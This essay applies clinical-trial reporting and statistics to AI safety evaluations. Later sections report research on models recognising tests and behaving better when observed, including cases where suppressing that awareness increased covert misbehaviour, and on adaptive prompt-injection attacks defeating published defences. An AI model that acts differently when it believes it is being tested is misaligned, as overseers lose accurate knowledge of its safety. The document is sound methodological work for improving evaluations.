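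Similarly, a flow diagram can show that 100 runs crashed in one arm and none in the other, but only rerunning them would recover the missing outcomes. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* acknowledges that a protocol can address every checklist item by fully describing a bad design. Hopewell and colleagues likewise warn against using CONSORT to judge a trial's quality, although they think it can help researchers plan better trials by drawing attention to the main issues.

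TARGET comes closer to a design rule for timing, because authors have to confirm that follow-up starts when they assign people to a treatment strategy. They couldn't truthfully confirm this if they started follow-up at sign-up for one group and at first use for the other. Still, the protection comes mainly from designing the study to imitate a trial. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025) write in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* that this framework avoids the biases, and that the checklist helps readers judge whether researchers applied it properly.

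A 2023 review, *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials*, examined 200 studies that used the framework and found that they often left out necessary information. The TARGET reporting guideline appeared in September 2025, so it's probably too early to know whether it has helped. *Raising the bar for causal inference* (Lumbard, 2025) announced that *PLOS Medicine* would ask for it in new submissions.

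### Did the checklists improve medical papers?

The largest body of evidence compares journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that don't. *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* combined 50 studies covering 16,222 trials. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of reporting, but only 7 of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was for allocation concealment (hiding the next assignment from whoever enrols participants), which papers in endorsing journals were 81 percent more likely to report (interval 37 to 140 percent).

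Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors and better authors, so better reporting in those journals may not be due to the checklist. The review describes the validity of its included studies as questionable, and Hopewell and colleagues accept that this comparison cannot prove a causal effect.

Randomised experiments on the publishing process give a clearer answer about particular ways of using the checklists. Speich and colleagues had journals email some peer reviewers a reminder of ten important items that authors often report badly. The published papers adequately reported this share of the ten items:

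| Type of paper | With reminder | Without reminder | Difference (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results, 243 papers | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Trial protocols, 178 papers | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

The reminders could have helped a little, but the intervals rule out a large improvement. The analysis left out manuscripts that the journals never published, which could have made the groups differ. But in the trial of results papers, 48 percent of manuscripts in each group were published, so unequal publication rates didn't cause a problem there.

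A more demanding intervention worked better. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomised 24 manuscripts. For half, a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight items and sent the authors specific requests. These manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.0 items after revision, compared with 5.7 under ordinary peer review. Adjusted for starting scores, the difference was 1.4 items (interval 0.3 to 2.6). Each check took an average of 87 minutes.

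This trial was also missing outcomes because the journal rejected three manuscripts in each group before revision. Blanco and colleagues scored each of these as eight minus its starting score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported paper is an editorial success. A rejected manuscript that started with two adequate items therefore counted as having six. This rule favours whichever group happened to have the worse papers rejected, which could noticeably change the result with only 12 manuscripts per group.

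A high score on a checklist can also hide the omission that matters most. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, reviewed 65 trials of medical AI. The typical trial satisfied 90 percent of the CONSORT-AI items that they assessed, but compliance was much lower for some of the items that would expose the three faults:

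| Item | Trials that satisfied it |
|---|---|
| Version of the algorithm | 20% |
| Access to the full protocol | 31% |
| Handling of poor or unavailable input data | 63% |
| Analysis of performance errors | 77% |

Ten of the trials reported using CONSORT-AI, and their median score was 96 percent, compared with 84 percent for the 41 that mentioned no guideline. Careful researchers may be more likely to use a checklist, so this gap doesn't show how much the checklist helped.

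Checklists don't seem to make much difference unless somebody verifies the answers. But the experiments measured how completely authors described their trials, and more complete descriptions don't necessarily mean less biased results.

### Standards written for AI evaluations

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for describing benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities in the reports that developers publish alongside new models. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and provide a three-page template.

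Several STREAM items would help readers detect unequal exposure. Developers following STREAM state the exact model version, the number of test questions, the number of runs and the safety measures active during testing. Readers can then see whether a model scored badly because it lacked knowledge or because its refusals were switched on. Developers also report uncertainty, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those criteria beforehand.

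STREAM's summary checklist has no item on stopping rules or on the number of unscored outputs. A developer could follow it without mentioning that 12 percent of one model's answers hit the length limit. Like CONSORT, STREAM is for assessing the quality of a report, not of the evaluation it describes.

Developers may object that publishing their methods would help people who want to misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which would provide a statement for the public report. Registration could work the same way. A developer could deposit a dated plan with such a body before testing, and the body could later confirm whether the developer followed it.

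For trials with human participants, the most detailed proposal is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026. It organises 33 guidelines around five principles:

| Principle | Question for the researchers |
|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the outcome measure the skill or harm in question? |
| Internal validity | Did access to the AI cause the difference? |
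| External validity | Which people, tasks and systems does the result apply to? |
| Statistical conclusion validity | Is there an effect, and how precisely did the study measure it? |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can other people check the work and repeat it? |

The guidelines cover both reporting and design. Researchers register a protocol and analysis plan, publish a flow diagram, and make intention-to-treat the main analysis. They monitor dropout in each arm during the trial and decide in advance what level would make them pause or stop. These stopping rules concern the quality of the data, so a team that also wants to stop when the results look good still needs adjusted significance thresholds.

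The guidelines replace the usual 0.05 significance threshold with 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications, or for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. The stricter threshold gives some protection against undisclosed looks at the data, because ten looks at the 0.005 level produce a false positive at most 5 percent of the time.

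But a stricter threshold makes exaggeration worse in small studies. When the true effect equals one standard error, results that pass in the expected direction average 3.2 times the true effect, up from 2.5 times under the looser threshold. A study large enough to have an 80 percent chance of passing the stricter threshold would overstate the effect by only about 10 percent, so the threshold makes sense only alongside the guidelines' requirement for adequate sample sizes.

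According to the paper, nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research. It recommends expert review and pilot testing, particularly of the parts adapted for AI, before anyone uses the framework to design studies or inform policy. But it also suggests that researchers use the guidelines as a checklist when planning trials, which is hard to reconcile with that recommendation. Still, most of the guidelines' components come from older fields that have long used them, so there is little need to wait for a pilot before adopting registration and intention-to-treat analysis.

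### A flow diagram for a model evaluation

CONSORT's flow diagram shows how many people entered each arm, how many left and why, and how many the researchers analysed. The CONSORT-AI version separates excluded participants from excluded input data, such as a scan too blurred for the AI to read. It also counts an input excluded after randomisation as a loss from the analysis.

A model evaluation can use the same idea. Removing a duplicate prompt before either model sees it just changes which prompts the result covers. Removing a prompt because of how a model answered can bias the comparison. In this invented example, a team tests a model with and without a safeguard on the same prompts:

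| Stage | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Duplicates removed before testing | 50 | 50 |
| Prompts planned | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Never sent, because the team stopped after seeing the results | 200 | 200 |
| Prompts sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Server timed out | 5 | 5 |
| Safeguard crashed | 0 | 40 |
| Answers received | 995 | 955 |
| Judge gave no usable verdict | 15 | 5 |
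| Answers scored | 980 | 950 |
| Refusals, scored as harmless | 210 | 480 |
| Harmful answers | 98 (10%) | 57 (6%) |

A report that gave only the 40 percent reduction in the last line of the table would omit that the team stopped early because of the results it had seen, and that it lost 50 outcomes in one arm and 20 in the other. Without assumptions about the missing outcomes, the safeguard's effect on the 1,000 prompts could be anywhere from a reduction of 6.1 percentage points to an increase of 0.9 points.

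Knowing why outcomes are missing narrows this range. The safeguard's 40 crashes would also happen in real use, and if the team therefore counts them as harmless, the reduction is between 3.1 and 6.1 points. The team could narrow it further by rerunning the prompts that timed out and having people score the answers that the judge couldn't.

A count of prompts doesn't measure exposure, so the team should report it separately for each arm: model version, test dates, tries per prompt, conversation turns and maximum answer length. If the team allowed retries, the diagram should count tries as well as prompts.

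### Ten people in a laboratory

Some researchers think formal hypothesis tests are the wrong tool for trials of what AI adds to human ability. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done laboratory biology. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1. Over three days, they tried to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, a harmless protein.

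On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. The final laboratory test detected proinsulin for three people with ChatGPT and two without. An exact test of the first-attempt result gives a p-value of about 0.52, so that result provides almost no evidence either way. The study couldn't have met the 0.005 threshold, because the p-value would have been 0.008 even if everyone with ChatGPT had succeeded and everyone else had failed.

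Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that aiming for statistical power makes little sense in such studies because participants vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is hard to measure. They also point out that regulators and developers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather record each person's mistakes and use of the AI in detail, and give observation as much weight as success rates.

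The strongest evidence for this view is an observation the researchers made while designing the study, which a p-value would not have captured. An earlier setup used a version of ChatGPT that could process video and speech, and it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The researchers concluded that refusing to give instructions for operating specific equipment might be a good safeguard.

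*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues for planned tests and power calculations. In a young field, an early false positive can shape later research and decisions about releasing models. Researchers also choose among many prompts, settings and analyses, and can easily find a favourable combination if they haven't committed to one. The paper cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which only about half of published claims replicated with new data, usually with effects less than half as large.

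Power calculations show what this standard costs. Where researchers have no better information, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 at the 0.005 level, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 296.

The ordinary 0.05 threshold would require about 175 people. Testing whether the effect differs between groups, such as novices and experts, takes about four times as many. The Active Site trial had 153 participants in total, and even its per-protocol result for growing cells would fall well short of the new threshold.

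Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a different rule for sample size. If a determined attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure, their rule calls for at least 100 people in the AI group, to observe successes that happen about 1 percent of the time. But 100 people would give only a 63 percent chance of seeing even one such success. A 95 percent chance would take about 300 people, which is close to what the power calculation requires.

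The two sides disagree mainly over whether a study should aim to establish the size of an effect. They disagree less about methods. The guidelines also recommend screen recordings, chat logs and interviews, and they treat p-values as a matter of degree. Romero-Severson and colleagues want large, rigorous studies as well as observation.

The guidelines' position is stronger when the claim is that a safeguard reduces harm by some amount. Three successes against one is very weak evidence because people vary, and watching them closely doesn't remove that variation. An observer can easily find a convincing explanation for a difference that was due to chance. Description is more useful earlier, when researchers are working out how people use an AI system and where a safeguard might help. A randomised trial could then test whether refusing equipment instructions makes people less successful.

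To avoid missing outcomes, Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend splitting the task into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next and every participant has a result for every stage. In their pilot, everyone who reached the third day succeeded, but only one person without ChatGPT got that far on the first attempt, compared with three with it. Comparing success on that day would therefore include only people who had passed the earlier stages.

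### Cost and speed

Trials like these take weeks or months to prepare and run, and the AI system may have changed by the time the results appear. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that nobody can run one for every new release. They propose one or more large studies, perhaps through a consortium, to find out where AI helps people, followed by automated tests of those skills for later models. This is a sensible compromise, but the automated tests would need occasional checks against new human trials, because people may learn to use later systems differently.

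The 33 guidelines address the rapid change in models partly by having researchers fix the model version during a trial and document it thoroughly. The result remains a clear finding about that version, even if it becomes less relevant to current ones. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't solve the underlying problem. To reduce costs, it proposes registration templates, sample size calculators and training. It predicts that adoption will take about a decade, as it did for an earlier set of open-science guidelines, although models change every few months.

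It also expresses doubt that researchers could adopt only some of the guidelines, because strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. That is true of a study's overall credibility, but partial adoption would still be worthwhile. A team that fixes its number of prompts in advance removes the bias from optional stopping, even if it does nothing about crashes.

For tests of models without human participants, the most useful steps take little time. A team can write down the number of prompts, the stopping rule, the tries per prompt and the treatment of blank answers on one page, and software can count the losses for the flow diagram. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a common standard could save time for developers who write model reports under commercial deadlines, because they would no longer have to decide what to include. An independent check would take more time, but if it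 took about as long as Blanco and colleagues' 87 minutes, it would be a small part of evaluating a model.

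## Where AI evaluation differs from clinical research

Clinical standards assume that the treatment stays the same, that patients can't be returned to their starting state, and that the disease doesn't change in response to the results. Tests of AI models can break all three assumptions. Some of these differences make it easier to avoid problems with stopping, missing outcomes and unequal exposure, while others make those problems worse or introduce new errors.

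### The same prompt in both arms

A patient usually gets either the drug or the placebo, but both arms of an AI test can answer the same prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much precision this gains. For n shared prompts, the variance of the difference between two models' average scores is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n,

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of single scores and ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompt. With separate prompts for each arm, the last term disappears. If both arms have the same variance σ², the formula becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. That is worth as much as doubling the number of prompts. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

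A correlation of about 0.5 seems to be common. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference between two models' scores is close to the variance of one model's score, as that correlation implies. In the safety training example, the correlation was 0.62.

Pairing helps much less when an intervention changes scores drastically. If training cut compliance from 10 percent to 0.5 percent, pairing would reduce the variance by only about 9 percent, even if the model had already complied before training with every prompt it still complied with afterward. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured a similar pattern with distorted images. Pairing reduced the standard error by about 40 percent under digital corruptions and by less than 10 percent under the most extreme distortion.

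Pairing, in which both arms answer the same prompts, reduces all three problems. It lowers the standard error, so a large early effect is less likely to arise by chance. If one arm's output is missing, the other arm's answer to the same prompt gives some indication of the missing result. Sending each prompt to both arms at the same time also removes differences in timing.

### Running a test again

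A model can answer the same prompt afresh many times, whereas doctors can't repeat a treatment on an unchanged patient. Averaging several answers to each prompt removes much of the randomness in the model's responses, but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. On a coding test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* estimates that two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to reach statistical significance in an unpaired comparison. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

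Teams can also rerun prompts after a server failure, but they may be tempted to choose which ones to rerun based on their scores. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that safety verdicts on the same prompt flipped at an average rate of 7.8 percent at a sampling temperature of 0 and 19.4 percent at a temperature of 1. Many bad results will therefore disappear on a rerun.

If a team reruns every harmful answer from the model with the safeguard, but not from the model without it, and keeps the second score, a useless safeguard will seem to work. With a true failure rate of 10 percent, the measured rate falls to 1 percent if every prompt is equally likely to fail. It falls to 7.5 percent if half of the failures come from prompts that always fail and half from prompts that fail half the time. Rerunning the harmful answers in both arms doesn't solve the problem, because it exaggerates real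 effects. A safeguard that halves a uniform failure rate from 10 to 5 percent would appear to cut it from 1 to 0.25 percent, a reduction of 75 percent instead of 50.

Reruns are fair if the team limits them to technical reasons it listed beforehand and applies the same criteria in both arms, whatever the score. Logs can also reveal scoring errors. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug that made one benchmark underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16 percent. Teams should fix such bugs, but a team that looks for them only after a disappointing score will miss the ones that make its results look better.

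### No patients to protect

The best reason to stop a drug trial early is that patients in one arm are suffering or dying because they aren't getting the better treatment. In AI evaluation, this reason applies mainly to trials with real users, since nobody suffers when a model answers more test prompts. A team testing a model can nearly always complete the evaluation as planned.

In AI evaluation, cost and release dates determine when testing stops. This causes no bias if the team fixed the budget and date before seeing any results. But if a good interim result brings the release forward and a bad one leads to more testing, the results for released models will tend to be exaggerated.

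AI developers can release a model on interim evidence and still finish the planned test. Clinical trials usually don't allow this, because once a drug clearly works, doctors should offer it to the control patients, which ends the comparison. Developers can keep running the old version of a model after releasing the new one, so they can complete the comparison and publish the final estimate.

### One trained model per arm

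A drug trial with a thousand patients tests the drug a thousand separate times, but an AI evaluation with a thousand prompts may test only one trained model in each arm. This is more like giving a new treatment to everyone in one hospital and the old treatment to everyone in another. Adding patients would make the estimated difference between the hospitals more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the treatment caused that difference.

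If a team trains m models with the same recipe and tests each on n separate prompts, the variance of the average failure rate is

τ²/m + σ²/(mn),

where τ² is the variance of the true failure rate from one training run to the next and σ² is the variance of a single score. More prompts shrink only the second term. In this example, the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and both arms fail about 10 percent of the time:

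| Training runs per arm | Prompts per run | Standard error from prompts alone | Full standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.13 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |

Increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 100,000 barely improves the estimate, but it makes the usual confidence interval about twenty times too narrow. Dividing the original 1,000 prompts among five training runs improves the estimate far more.

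Two points is a plausible figure for τ, and it is smaller than the typical deviation of 3.4 points that Chang and colleagues found in their small models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for several refusal-training recipes, and the largest gaps were 2.3 points in harmful answers and 8 points in needless refusals on one test. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of an identical defence differed by 8 points in harm before any attack, although some of that gap came from randomness in the answers. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the computing they require. They also found that repeated tests of the same model varied more after fine-tuning than before, so the two arms may not be equally noisy.

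A company can ignore τ if it claims only that its released model is safer than the previous one. τ matters for claims about a training method, where the three faults also arise at the level of training runs. A team that retrains until the result looks good is using optional stopping with a tiny sample, and any training run it abandons is a missing outcome.

Tasks can cause the same problem as training runs. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six models on eleven tasks in which an innocent instruction would make a robot do something dangerous. Unsafe actions rose from 14 percent when the models answered questions in a chat to 47 percent when they controlled a simulated robot arm. Treating each of the roughly 1,300 episodes as independent would give an interval of about 28 to 38 points for the 33-point difference. Alt treats the task as the unit and gets an interval of 22 to 43 points. *Statistical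 Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a multilevel model for grouped questions and suggests checking it against Miller's simpler correction for clusters.

### Versions that change during a study

A drug trial can use the same molecule from beginning to end, but a company may update a hosted model at any time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes interviews with 16 people who had run trials of AI. They reported trouble with changing models and with participants who keep getting more used to AI.

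Testing a model with and without a safeguard at different times is a worse fault when the model is hosted, because an update can change the model between the two tests. Suppose such a model fails on 10 percent of prompts in March, and an update lowers this to 7 percent in April. A team that tests the model alone in March and with a useless safeguard in April will report a 30 percent reduction in failures. If the update had made the model worse, the same schedule could have hidden the benefit of a safeguard that works.

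Running both arms at the same time removes this bias, but if the model is updated during the study, the result may not hold for either version. If a safeguard prevents 4 points of harm on the old version and none on the new one, a trial that spends half its time on each will find an average effect of 2 points. The team can avoid this by fixing the version, if the provider allows it. Otherwise, the team can alternate between the arms throughout and analyse the periods before and after the update separately. The judge is often a hosted model too, so it may also change during the study. The team can check whether its scoring has changed by having it score the same set of answers at the start and end.

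### Models that recognise a test

People in drug trials know that researchers are watching them, but blinding keeps that knowledge roughly equal between the arms. In AI evaluations, safety training could change how often a model recognises a test, or how it behaves when it does.

Suppose a model fails on 10 percent of prompts before training, whether or not it recognises a test. After training, it fails on 2 percent of prompts that look like a test and still fails on 10 percent of those that seem to come from ordinary users. If half of the evaluation prompts look like a test, the measured failure rate is 6 percent. The team would report a 40 percent reduction even though the failure rate for ordinary users had not changed. They would not detect this mistake even with a fixed sample size, complete data and equal exposure.

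There is good evidence that recent models can distinguish tests from real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Anthropic looked in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognized a test. These signs appeared in about 26 percent of problems on a software benchmark and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports an internal distinction between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six open models studied. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was in a test.

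The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is more mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased covert misbehaviour and adding such reasoning reduced it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes similar work at Anthropic, where steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying that it recognised a test sometimes made it more likely to take misaligned actions. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, many of the internal features that became more prominent during that model's alignment training related to fake or suspicious content. This pattern would inflate a measured effect of training.

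However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing statements that the model was being evaluated had at most small effects on its answers. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when their actions seem to have no real consequences, which would make a safeguard look less effective than it is, rather than more.

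Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, changed only the framing of 200 harmful prompts and tested 35 open models:

| Framing | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the answer | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

Mentioning a grader lowered compliance by 4.8 points, more than training did in the safety training example. But telling the models that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, so they weren't just responding to being graded. Any reminder that the answer mattered may have made them more cautious.

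Discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test is a poor remedy because it would create missing outcomes, probably more of them in one arm. Heidari and colleagues found that the share of answers with any sign of stated recognition rose from 0.9 percent for one base model to 6.1 percent after all of its training. Such statements are also a poor guide to what happens inside a model, since their correlation with the internal signal never exceeded 0.19.

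Comparing the arms under both test-like and ordinary conditions works better. If the safeguard's effect is 4 points in one and zero in the other, the team knows that the effect depends on the conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that a single average can't reveal this, because a model that behaves perfectly in tests and terribly elsewhere can have the same average as one that is mediocre everywhere. Making tests more realistic also helps. In early versions of SayDo, models often suspected they were being tested, so Alt put one or two harmless jobs before each dangerous one. Some tests have no ordinary counterpart, though, so nobody can measure the difference between the two conditions for them.

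### Judges that err differently by arm

Researchers rarely argue about whether a patient has died. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge that was 80 percent accurate on both systems made them look 14 points apart, although both had a true attack success rate of 50 percent. The error rates in the example imply these counts for 1,000 answers from each system:

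| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge scores as harmful | 380 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Harmless answers that the judge scores as harmful | 80 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Answers that the judge scores correctly | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

If t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags, the measured rate is tα + f(1 − α), where α is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the correction, which amounts to solving this for α:

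α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and for system B, (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60. Both equal 0.5, as they should.

The correction works only with separate values of t and f for each system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are fragile for this reason. If a team averaged the judge's errors over both systems, it would get corrected rates of 38 and 62 percent, and the false difference would grow from 14 points to 23. Estimating separate values precisely takes many human labels. Even if people labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers from each system, errors in t and f alone would give the corrected difference a standard error of about 6.5 points.

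In practice, judges do err differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models can give incoherent answers to safety prompts, and that automatic judges score these unreliably. A judge's errors are therefore likely to differ before and after fine-tuning. A crude judge can also hide an effect. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, a keyword-matching judge put the effect of mentioning a grader at 0.5 points instead of 4.8.

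Random mistakes by the judge matter less than systematic bias. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped its judge's labels in 1,000 simulations and found that the model ranking stayed stable, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. For a claim about one safeguard, the most useful check is to have people score a random sample of answers from both arms without knowing which arm each came from. Pairing helps somewhat less when a judge replaces most of the human scoring. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) found that automatic scores usually track the difference between two systems less well than they track each system's own score.

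### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can read about an AI safeguard and design their next attempt around it, whereas diseases seldom change because someone has published a trial, although bacteria do evolve resistance. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) recounts how defences with low published attack success rates failed under adaptive testing in 2025. The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks the developers tried, but they were poor estimates of what a determined attacker could do.

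Some defences have held in later tests. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an AI agent's actions against fixed rules instead of relying on the model to refuse. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. They describe this as one small result from a weak model and a single kind of attack.

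Adaptation can also make exposure unequal even when each arm faces the same number of attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 percent of goals against the model on which testers developed it, and on 10 percent against any other version. If they develop it on the undefended model and reuse it on a defended one, a useless defence will seem to prevent three quarters of successful attacks. If they develop it on the defended model, the same defence will seem to quadruple the attack's success rate. In a fair comparison, testers have the same time and information to attack each arm separately. Anthropic similarly notes that different failure rates between models in its own audits may partly mean that the auditors didn't find the most revealing set-up for each one.

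### How far the medical comparison holds

These differences support a reasonable argument that treating AI evaluations like clinical trials is misleading. A trial result sounds like a lasting fact about a treatment, but an AI result may apply only to one training run, one model version, one judge and the attacks in use at the time. A narrow confidence interval makes the AI result look more general than it is. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that developers should restrict their safety claims to the conditions under which they tested.

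Kaur argues that the core logic of medicine still transfers. Early drug approvals took the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, medical researchers kept running trials but learned to calculate how much a trial of a given size can show. The same calculation works for a benchmark. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds that the harm rate is 1 percent rather than 0.5 percent fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.1 percent rather than 0.05 percent fall by a factor of only 1.3, so the same result provides very little evidence about rare harms.

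The main dispute is over Kaur's assumption that the prompts are roughly independent. Suppose one in five dangerous models would recognise the test and pass every prompt. A clean result is then at least a fifth as likely from a dangerous model as from a perfectly safe one, so it can't raise the odds that the model is safe more than fivefold, even with a million prompts. Kaur accepts that this limit applies if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested.

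The logic therefore seems sound, but its usefulness depends on the kind of harm. When ordinary users are harmed by accident, for example because a chatbot handles their distress badly, nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard. Their conversations are much like patients in a trial, so clinical methods carry over with few changes. When misuse is deliberate, a randomised comparison can still show which of two safeguards better withstands a given attack, but someone worried about skilled attackers would usually learn more from trying a new attack on the defended model than from running another 10,000 of the old prompts.
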